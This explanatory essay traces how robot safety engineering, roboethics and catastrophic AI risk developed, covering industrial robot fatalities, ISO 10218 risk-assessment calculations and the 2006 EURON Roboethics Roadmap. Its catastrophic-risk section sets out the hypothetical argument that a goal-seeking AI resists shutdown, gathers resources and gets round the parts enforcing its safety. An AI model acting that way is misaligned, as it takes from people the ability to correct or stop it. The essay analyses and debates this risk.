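# Robot safety, roboethics and catastrophic AI risk: how the traditions met

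## What robot safety, roboethics and catastrophic AI risk each mean

Robot safety, roboethics and the study of catastrophic AI risk all deal with harm from machines that act on their own. Robot safety is the engineering practice of preventing robots from injuring people through risk assessment, safeguards and standards. Roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of a civilisation. The fields grew up largely apart, and their members use words such as "safety" and "long-term" differently.

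Some systems are both robots and AI, while others are only one of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts as AI any artificial computational system whose complex behaviour helps it reach goals. Such a system can be pure software, as a chess program is. A robot is a physical machine that moves and exerts force, for instance through a gripper or a wheel. The typical factory robot is not AI in this sense, because it follows a fixed script and learns nothing. A home robot that recognises a cup and plans a route across the room is both robot and AI. Suppose it is carrying a hot drink to someone in an armchair. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which an imaginary robot called Tony must not spill a drink on a person or a dog. Researchers in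 robot safety, roboethics and catastrophic AI risk could each ask different questions about such a robot.

### Robot safety

The people who practise robot safety are engineers at robot makers, integrators (the firms that fit a robot into a particular workplace), employers, and the committees and inspectors who write and enforce the rules. They mostly fear bodily injury, which they break down into hazards, or potential sources of harm. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the manual for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists hazards such as an arm that strikes a worker, a gap between robot and post where a limb can be crushed, a part that flies out of a broken gripper, and a burst hydraulic hose.

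The central method is the risk assessment. A team lists the tasks people do around the robot, identifies the hazards in each task, judges the risk and chooses a measure to reduce it. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by guards and sensors, then training, procedures and protective clothing. Some measures, such as a monitored speed limit, are safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The assessment covers the working life of one installation. This includes assembly, programming and repair, because studies from Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites found that many accidents happen during this work rather than in normal operation.

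Home robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers "mobile servant robots", among others, and sets requirements to eliminate risks or reduce them "to an acceptable level". That phrase fairly describes what counts as a solution in this field, where nobody promises zero injuries. The maker considers how people will use the robot, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards and reduces the risk until what remains is tolerable.

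A safety engineer who saw the robot with the hot drink would ask what happens if someone steps in front of it. If the robot brakes hard while holding an open cup, it can throw hot coffee over that person. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, point out that earlier work on stopping robot arms assumed an empty arm, for which full braking is fine. Their controller models the liquid as a pendulum that swings when the cup accelerates. During the stop, it repeatedly recomputes the fastest way to halt while keeping the liquid below the rim. In a round cup of radius R, a surface that tilts by an angle β relative to the cup climbs R tan β up the wall, so in a cup of radius 4 cm, filled to 2 cm below the rim, the surface can tilt about 27 degrees before the liquid reaches the rim. On a real seven-jointed arm carrying water, the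 method stopped the arm quickly without a spill.

Tsai and colleagues extend the engineer's question to situations that nobody planned for, such as a chair moving into the robot's path, a new order arriving while it still holds the cup, or a slippery floor. The robot may then fail at its errand, but it must not scald anyone. They count physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself, and exclude privacy and wider social harms unless these lead to physical harm. They also assume that the parts of the robot that carry out the task cannot bypass the part that enforces safety. This is a reasonable engineering requirement for today's household robots, but the argument for catastrophic risk does not take it for granted.

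### Roboethics and machine ethics

Roboethics covers much of what Tsai and colleagues set aside. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, named the field in 2002, and it brings together roboticists, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) list worries including loss of privacy, emotional bonds with machines, technology addiction, misuse, unequal access to the technology, and who is responsible when a robot does harm.

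Veruggio and Operto looked ten years ahead, which was as far as they thought they could reasonably foresee developments. They called questions about robot consciousness, free will and emotions premature and only hinted at them. In the survey of roboticists' attitudes that they report, the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui applied even the label "long-term" to those who worried about the gap between rich and poor countries or between young and old. Veruggio and Operto offered a directory of open issues for parliaments, ethics committees, professional bodies and laboratories to work through, which they said was not a declaration of principles. They also cited the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a threatened harm even before science has fully established its causes.

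A roboethicist considering the robot with the hot drink would look at the people around it. They would ask whether the person in the armchair agreed to a camera in the living room, and whether the maker or the owner is responsible if the drink scalds someone. Fortune (2026) described a home robot, 1X's Neo, that makes the question about the camera pressing. Neo has a soft body and moves slowly, which is good robot safety but doesn't protect the privacy of the people it lives with. For a complicated chore such as cleaning the bathroom, an employee in a virtual-reality headset has to take over its body and cameras remotely, so a stranger can look around the room.

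Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into a machine. People confuse it with roboethics, partly because "robot ethics" has been used as a name for both. The two differ in whether people or the machine must do the moral reasoning. Veruggio and Operto wrote that their target was "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", not an artificial ethics for the robot. Anderson and Anderson make the same distinction in *Machine Ethics*, writing that in ethics for people who use machines, the burden always rests with the people. They want machines that can reach acceptable decisions themselves, because an owner who must supervise every move loses the benefit of an autonomous machine.

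One of their examples is a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her on the importance of her medication, while a relative watches over the internet, perhaps without her knowledge. A roboethicist would ask whether anyone should sell or install such a system without her consent. A machine ethicist would ask which principle the robot should apply when her health and her independence conflict.

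The philosopher James Moor introduced the usual terms for classifying machines as ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot or a robot that always slows down near people, behaves acceptably because its designers built in constraints. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and calculates with them. A robot would need to be an explicit agent to decide whether to hand a scalding cup to someone with shaky hands who insists on it.

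One method for the calculation comes from act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. For each person affected, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or pain by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results for each possible act and picks the act with the highest total. Susan Leigh Anderson rejects this method as too simple and prefers a set of duties, any of which a stronger duty may override. Conflicts between duties are settled by a principle generalised from judgements about particular cases.

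It is doubtful whether machine ethics has a stable subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that weak versions hardly amount to having an ethics, and that strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. The Italian essay *Elementi di roboetica* treats machine ethics as a second level of roboethics, since designers write the robot's code of conduct. That is a sensible way to relate the two, though it fits rules written by designers better than principles that a machine learns from examples.

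### Catastrophic AI risk

The extreme case of catastrophic AI risk is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, focuses its account of the 2000s and after mainly on Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Online communities and research centres grew up in the same period. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Its mission was to build advanced AI safely, for the sake of the enormous good it might do.

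The typical concern is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Dates matter less here than in the other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that 30 years or 3,000 makes no real difference to the logic of the argument. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey in which leading AI scientists expected machines that could do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought it very hard to say when. A solution would either keep people in control of a system more capable than they are or achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Safety engineers learn from accident reports, but this is of limited help here because nobody could collect reports on a permanent loss of control and improve the next version.

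In simplified form, the argument has four steps.

1. A capable AI system pursues a goal. It compares possible plans and chooses the one that best achieves the goal.
2. The designers specify the goal imperfectly. They leave out something they care about, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.
3. Keeping resources and staying switched on help with most goals. The system therefore has a reason to do both, almost whatever its goal is.
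4. A system more capable than people may prevail when they try to correct it, and they may then lose control for good.

Step 3 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis of 2012. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents it as the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because these are useful for so many ends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites mathematical work by Turner and colleagues that finds a statistical tendency of this sort. As a toy calculation, suppose that switching the system off leads to one outcome, that staying on leaves nine others within reach, and that the system's goal is a random ranking of all ten. Being off is then the best outcome for one goal in ten, and a good planner with any other goal stays on. With ninety-nine other outcomes, being off is best for one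 goal in a hundred. However, designers do not choose goals at random, and a goal that gives great weight to accepting shutdown changes the count.

Step 4 separates the argument from ordinary worries about faulty machines. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that a system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but the damage is limited by the power it already has, and people have a chance to notice and correct the fault. A system that seeks power tries to exceed that limit. In robot safety terms, Tsai and colleagues' assumption no longer holds, because the part that carries out the task may find a way round the part that enforces safety.

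*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that step 3 conflates two claims. Power may be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Most people would be richer after a successful bank robbery, for example, but most don't attempt one. The argument also needs agents so indifferent to the consequences that they would find disempowering humanity acceptable. Defenders reply by citing step 2. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that an AI that chose a gentler way of dealing with human opposition would already have absorbed many human values, which is what step 2 puts in doubt. The exchange reflects an older dispute over whether greater rationality brings better moral understanding. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held that it does. The argument for catastrophic risk assumes that it need not, a view Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. In 2023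 the *Review of the Evidence* judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak, but it predates the AI agents now in use.

None of the four steps requires a robot body, malice or consciousness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain, and the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the human-like robots of science fiction with AI as ordinary as a search algorithm. Step 1 requires only planning, which a chess program can do. Step 3 requires only that resources be useful, and an AI could reach step 4 without disliking anyone. Because none of this depends on consciousness, Veruggio and Operto were not judging this argument when they put robot consciousness beyond their horizon.

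Someone from this third group would ask about the robot's objective rather than the cup, and about what the same objective would lead to in a far more capable system. If the robot's only objective is to get the drink to the armchair, a person who reaches for the off switch is an obstacle, because a robot that is off can't deliver anything. A household robot that acted on this would be a nuisance, but its owner could contain it. The third group worries about the same flaw in a system that nobody can contain.

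### The cases

- 1970s to 2020s: engineers fence factory robots off from workers, and later let the two share a workspace.
- 2006: roboticists and scholars of the humanities draw up the EURON Roboethics Roadmap.
- 1942 and the 2000s: Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, as roboticists and the Singularity Institute read them.
- 2011–2014: a call for "AI safety engineering", and an interview with a researcher in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property.
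- 2014–2017: roboticists answer the superintelligence argument.
- 2016: the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes a cleaning robot as its example.
- 2016–2017: the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a robot that can resist shutdown, beside the engineer's emergency stop.
- 2016–2019: a European Parliament resolution and a guideline from the engineers' association IEEE cover near-term and catastrophic concerns together.
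- 2020s: large AI models begin to control robots.

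## The industrial robot cell and the collaborative robot

On 25 January 1979 a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot fetched parts from a storage rack, and that day it was running slowly. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, Williams climbed into the rack to get the parts himself, and the arm struck him in the head. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, reports that the robot kept working and nobody found him for another half an hour. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, claiming that the robot had no safety mechanisms and did not sound a warning. The jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

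Two years later, a robot's mechanical arm killed Kenji Urada, aged 37, while he was checking the robot after a malfunction at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. This robot had a chain fence around it, but IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* reports that Urada jumped over the fence and accidentally switched the robot on. Both men had entered the robot's space because it was not working properly, which turned out to be typical of robot accidents.

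### Deaths and injuries since then

US records of workplace deaths had no separate code for robots, so Layne, a researcher at the US occupational safety institute NIOSH, searched the written descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and checked each match by hand. The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power, and 34 involved robots fixed in place. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The type of maintenance was recorded for 17 of those, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In the first robot-related death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984, a worker had walked into a die-casting cell without shutting off the power.

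Layne thinks the count is probably too low, since some descriptions may contain none of the search words. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, so the total probably depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a robot. Layne found seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This fits a falling risk per robot but doesn't prove it, because the death counts cover only the United States.

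Figures for later years are rougher. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* list 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine involved a death, one of them from natural causes, and a few of the other eight may have involved ordinary machinery rather than robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA collected from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of these, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly resulted in broken legs and feet.

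The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio, where Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) counted 1,076 claims, including one death, in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years, and the researchers suggest that safety standards may partly explain the fall. That is plausible, but these are counts and not rates, so they would also change with the number of people working near robots. The researchers classed three quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but they applied the label to ordinary assembly, material handling and welding too, so the figure does not show that most claims involved robots that work beside people.

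### Risk assessment, step by step

The standards Suresh and colleagues have in mind are mainly ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and its American counterpart, R15.06. Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers and part 2 is for integrators. R15.06 is older, with work on it going back to 1982. Its 1999 edition introduced a structured hazard assessment, and its 2012 edition adopted the text of ISO 10218. In the United States, R15.06 counts as guidance, and OSHA notes that such consensus standards are not OSHA regulations.

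Under both standards, the engineer starts with a risk assessment, following the procedure in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The first step is to define the machine's limits: its purpose, how far and how fast it moves, who will be near it, and how many years it will be used. For a robot that stacks boxes on pallets, the reach has to include the box in the gripper, which extends beyond the arm. The people near it include the operator, cleaners, and the technicians who clear jams. The engineer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard to save a minute.

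Next the engineer lists the hazards in each task. When a technician goes in to straighten a fallen box, the arm may start up and strike him or trap him against the pallet. The gripper may lose suction and drop a box, and with the power off the arm may sag under its own weight.

The engineer then judges how bad the injury from each hazard could be, how often and how long someone is exposed to it, and whether that person could get out of the way. For hazards that a control system has to deal with, another standard, ISO 13849-1, gives each of these questions two possible answers and assigns the eight combinations to five "performance levels". The levels run from a (the least demanding) to e and set how reliable the protection must be.

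In the technician's case, a blow from the arm could kill, so the severity is high. He enters the cell rarely and briefly, so the exposure is low. He has little chance of avoiding an arm that starts without warning. Together these give level d. If he had to go in every few minutes, the level would be e. If instead the arm moved slowly enough for him to step aside, it would be c. Competent engineers can disagree about whether he could step aside, and so arrive at different levels.

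The engineer chooses measures only after this, considering design changes before safeguards and warnings. For the palletiser, a better conveyor might stop the boxes from falling over, or the integrator could move the point where jams occur outside the fence. The order makes sense because the later measures depend more on how people behave. A warning sign works only if people read and obey it, while preventing a jam removes the need to enter the cell to clear it. The engineer then repeats the assessment, because a measure can create a new hazard, as when a fence shuts someone in with the robot.

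### Fences, interlocks and reliability

The traditional industrial robot works in a cell, a fenced area that people enter only when the robot has stopped. The fence must be far enough from the robot that nobody can reach over or through it to the moving parts. Urada's death shows why a fence is not enough by itself. The gate needs an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate, and the fence must be hard to climb.

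Restarting the robot safely is harder. If it started again whenever the gate closed, someone who shut the gate out of habit could kill a colleague inside. The usual solution is a separate reset button outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. Maintenance workers also use lockout, in which each worker who goes in puts a personal padlock on the main power switch. Nobody can turn the power on until every worker has come out and removed their padlock.

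A death in South Korea in September 2026 fits this pattern closely. 설 (2026) reported in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that a palletising robot at a food plant in Goseong developed a fault during a test. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave, but missed a contractor in his forties who was still inside arranging products on a pallet. The robot restarted and crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. Police and the labour ministry opened investigations. Lockout exists for this situation, since it doesn't rely on the person at the controls noticing that someone is still inside.

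An interlock can fail if, for example, the contacts of a gate switch weld together and the robot keeps moving after the gate opens. Engineers therefore treat the whole chain, from the switch to the controller to the relays that cut the motor power, as one safety function and estimate how often it will fail dangerously. At performance level d, the chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. Designers commonly reach this level with two independent channels, such as two switches and two relays, plus a circuit that compares them. If one channel fails, the other still stops the robot, and the comparison reveals the fault.

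Level d still permits some dangerous failures. A thousand robots running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year. At the worst rate the level permits, one safety function on each robot would produce almost nine dangerous failures across the group in that time. Such a failure harms somebody only if that person is relying on the function before anyone has found and repaired the fault.

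### Speed and separation monitoring

A collaborative application, where a person and a moving robot share a workspace, may have no fence. ISO 10218 listed the ways of doing this in 2011 but gave little detail on how to carry them out. ISO added that detail in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot from touching anyone while it moves. Scanners or cameras measure how far away the person is, and the robot slows down or stops as the person gets closer.

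*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual layout, with three zones around the robot. It runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone and at reduced speed when the person enters the yellow one, and it stops when the person reaches the red one. The size of the zones follows from a simple requirement, that the robot must have come to rest before the person can get to it. With constant speeds, the smallest safe distance S is

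S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C combines the allowances for errors in measuring where the person and robot are and for the distance a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it.

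Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while braking. Suppose also that the allowances come to 0.2 metres. If nobody measures the person's speed, the engineer uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. In the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to react and stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With the allowances, the total is 1.09 metres, so the robot must begin its stop before the person gets closer than that.

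At 0.5 m/s and the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.15 seconds over about 0.04 metres, and the required distance drops to 0.69 metres. Most of the reduction is because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops.

The calculated distance is only as reliable as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates just 0.236 metres for a commercial arm moving at 5 m/s, before any allowance for the sensor or for locating the person. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 metres while doing so. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 metres. The person's speed matters just as much. Someone running at 3 m/s towards the robot in the first example would need 1.65 metres rather than 1.09.

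### Power and force limiting

The other main method lets the robot touch people if it does so gently. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, and the integrator uses these to calculate a permissible speed. Contact can be transient, when the robot bumps into a body part that is free to move away, or quasi-static, when it clamps the body part against something and the force persists.

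The calculation for a bump treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. When the robot hits it, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring. This energy is ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the robot, m_R, with that of the body part, m_H:

μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F holds the energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives

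v = F / √(μk)

The specification defines m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts, plus the mass of the load. If the moving parts weigh 20 kg and the gripper is empty, m_R is 10 kg. ISO/TS 15066 has the same force limits for the hand and the chest, 280 newtons for a bump and 140 newtons for clamping. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.) The resulting speed limits still differ greatly.

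| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Reduced mass with this robot | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Speed limit if free to move | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Speed limit if clamped | 0.16 m/s | 0.28 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside, while the chest is heavy and stays in the way. The chest is also softer, but not by enough to make up for its mass. Clamping reverses the order. A hand lying against a table can't move away, so the robot's full effective mass of 10 kg counts, and the hand, which is stiffer than the chest, reaches its force limit sooner. For clamping, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) requires that the body part could absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy within the clamping limit.

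The integrator has to decide whether contact will be clamping or a bump, and the decision changes the speed limit for contact with the hand by a factor of more than eight. The specification does not settle every case. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a research paper named after the specification, considers a hand that is pinned for only a moment. The contact is constrained, as in clamping, but very short, as in a bump. The paper sets out four interpretations that lead to different risk assessments.

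The integrator must also check the pressure, because a corner concentrates the force on a small patch of skin. If the pressure limit is p and the contact area is A, the permissible force is pA, so halving the area halves both the permissible force and the permissible speed. Rounded edges and padding therefore allow the robot to move faster.

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a metal square, 1.4 centimetres across, against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each person reported the onset of pain. The limit for each place is the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so most of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of earlier literature on minor injuries such as bruises. In most cases, the limits for bumps are double those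 for clamping. The specification warns that the pain limits rest on a single study in a little-researched area. Since the volunteers were healthy adults, the figures are also a poor guide to how a child or a frail old person would fare.

In other respects the calculation errs on the side of caution. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed "severely conservative". Half the moving mass is often much more than the mass the person feels, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* likewise finds that the constant mass generally gives lower speed limits than a mass calculated for each posture.

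Measurements support the view that a better-equipped robot could go faster. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested robot arms covered with a soft skin that senses contact. With the skin wired to the emergency stop, an arm could move at 0.45 m/s, still slow for a factory, in a clamping test for which the specification's formula gave 0.13 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most robots that limit force operate as if contact were always possible, so they move slowly even when the nearest person is across the room. Some researchers have therefore combined the two methods, so that the robot monitors separation while people are far away and limits force when they come close.

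### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

In 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 that incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, the supplementary guidance on robots and people sharing a workspace. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reported that the revision took nearly eight years and that a matching edition of R15.06 was expected later that year. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of the old and new texts.

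The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding machines as well as the arm, so buying an arm advertised as safe around people doesn't by itself make a task safe. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which researchers fitted sharp tools, such as a screwdriver and a knife, to a lightweight arm of the kind sold for work beside people. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue. The integrator must now measure the forces and pressures that arise when the finished application touches someone. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs, and think it may slow the spread of collaborative applications where they aren't strictly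 needed.

There are now two classes of robot. Class I covers robots whose arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. Everything else is Class II. The safety functions of Class II robots generally have to reach performance level d, as those of all robots did before. Class I robots need only level b, which allows dangerous failures up to ten times as often. This seems reasonable, since 50 newtons is little more than a third of the clamping limit for a hand, though a sharp tool could still cause injury at that force.

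The standard also sets out safety functions that the old edition left out or only implied. One is an interlock against unintended restarts. Others limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance so that they stay within the values used in the separation calculation. If a heavier load made the robot in the earlier example need 0.4 metres to brake, a person 1.09 metres away would no longer be safe.

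The cybersecurity requirements are new. An intruder who broke into the control system could raise a speed limit or switch off a safety function while people rely on it. Makers and integrators must therefore assess whether someone could break in and, where this could endanger people, protect the system, for example with user authentication. The software settings for safety functions also need a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings that reveals any change to them. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes the cybersecurity requirement as applying only as far as it concerns robot safety, so it doesn't cover the theft of production data.

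### What the method assumes

All of this assumes that engineers can list the hazards in advance. In a factory they mostly can, because the robot stays in one place and repeats a tested program, and the employer decides who comes near. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 increased the number of tasks that an integrator must consider from 10 to 22, ranging from commissioning to disposal. The assumption is less reliable for what people do when something goes wrong, as in Urada's case, although several decades of accident reports have made a jam foreseeable. It also weakens outside the factory. A home contains children, pets and furniture that nobody has listed in a risk assessment. ISO 10218 excludes robots for homes, hospitals and encounters with the public, and it does not cover the hazards of a robot that moves about.

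The calculations above also depend on the robot being unable to exceed a certain speed, leave a certain space or take longer than a certain time to stop. Monitoring enforces these limits whatever the program tells the arm to do, so in principle they can also contain a robot whose movements come from a learned controller. However, the limits concern speed, force and position, and a robot can do harm while staying within all of them, for example by handing someone the wrong chemical at 0.2 m/s. Stopping is also less safe for some robots than for others, since a robot that balances on two legs falls over if it loses power.

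Finally, engineers assume that the machine does not work against its safeguards, though they expect that some people will. Workers bypass interlocks to save time, and the new cybersecurity rules deal with intruders who mean harm. A reliability figure like one dangerous failure in a million hours is a poor guide to such interference, because it describes parts that break regardless of whether anybody is in the cell, while an intruder can choose a moment when somebody is inside. The argument for catastrophic AI risk concerns a machine that could do the same in pursuit of its own goal, and a low failure rate would offer little assurance against such a machine. The engineers' assumption is sound for the robots that ISO 10218 was written to cover, because a factory arm that repeats a fixed program makes no plans and has no goal that a locked gate could block.

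## The EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006

ISO 10218 excludes homes, hospitals and public places, but by the early 2000s some roboticists expected their machines to be used in all three. Before that happened, they wanted to discuss what robot designers owe the public. Gianmarco Veruggio, who headed a Genoa association called Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and liked its similarity to "bioethics". In *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) he argued that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only after events shocked the public, when many people already wanted to halt the work or control it strictly. He thought roboticists still had time to address the ethics of their field before a similar shock.

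At a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001, the theologian José María Galván spoke about the ethics of technology, which he called "technoethics". The idea grew out of his work with Paolo Dario, a roboticist in Pisa. Dario thought the engineer's job had changed because industrial robots were used by trained specialists, while the new robots would have to cooperate with the general public.

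### From Sanremo to Genoa

The First International Symposium on Roboethics took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Alfred Nobel's former villa in Sanremo. The closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists among the speakers the roboticists Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. The second day included talks on robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly people.

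Two proposals at the symposium's final round table led to organized work on roboethics. Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society within the engineers' association IEEE, suggested that the society create an ad hoc committee. Henrik Christensen, who coordinated the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), suggested a workshop. The IEEE society set up its technical committee on roboethics the same year, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as members, and they held a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005.

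In February 2004, a few weeks after Sanremo, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. The declaration listed three expectations for the next generation of robots: they would coexist with people as partners, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. These expectations did not commit robot builders to anything. The signatories also called for standards, though mainly to make robots more acceptable to the public.

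EURON paid for the workshop that Christensen had proposed. Veruggio first planned it for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organisers chose participants for their previous work on roboethics or technoethics, their openness to other cultures and their interest in applied ethics. These criteria favoured people already part of the discussion. The workshop produced the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), a 42-page document with contributions from more than 50 people in the sciences and humanities. *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio), a conference paper with almost the same title, reports that more than 50 experts from Europe, the United States and Japan also expressed interest in the planned round of comments.

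### What the contributors left out on purpose

The contributors limited themselves to the next ten years and to the ethics of people. They asked whether Asimov's fictional laws could ever become an ethics for robots, but left the question open. They set robot consciousness aside as premature and did not discuss whether people should treat robots as slaves or owe them rights. They considered some issues too urgent to wait, including terrorism, the use of military robots against populations that have none, and implants that repair or enhance the body.

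EURON's research roadmap, the parent project, looked 20 years ahead. Roboticists in the network were therefore planning technology twice as far ahead as they were prepared to discuss its ethics.

Even the people whom the contributors described as thinking long-term had fairly immediate concerns. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had sorted the roboticists at Sanremo into three groups. One group considered its work purely technical and took no interest in ethics. Another asked short-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions and help the elderly. The long-term group, concerned with the digital divide, wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. This is a serious concern, and it is long-term in that it is about the purpose of robotics. But the "long-term" positions in the *Roadmap* did not include concern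 about human extinction, as a reader could easily assume from the term.

An outsider noticed the same absence at the time. Amor Mundi's blog post *Roboethics (What, Virginia, No Singularity?)* (2004) pointed out that the word "singularity", a sudden break in history that some people expect superhuman intelligence to cause, seemed to be missing from the Sanremo abstracts. This pleased the blogger, who thought such talk often distracted people from the real social questions, though he joked that the participants might have talked of nothing else behind the scenes. Abstracts are weak evidence of what people say over two days, but the *Roadmap* supports his observation.

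### How the Roadmap received Hall and Joy

In his 2005 paper, Veruggio had presented the danger to humanity as an ongoing debate. He quoted the physicist and Nobel peace laureate Joseph Rotblat, who warned against thinking computers and robots that replicate themselves without control. He also cited Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the article's subtitle, the magazine warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". For the optimists, Veruggio quoted J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute in the United States. Veruggio thought the questions were reasonable but sometimes put too dramatically.

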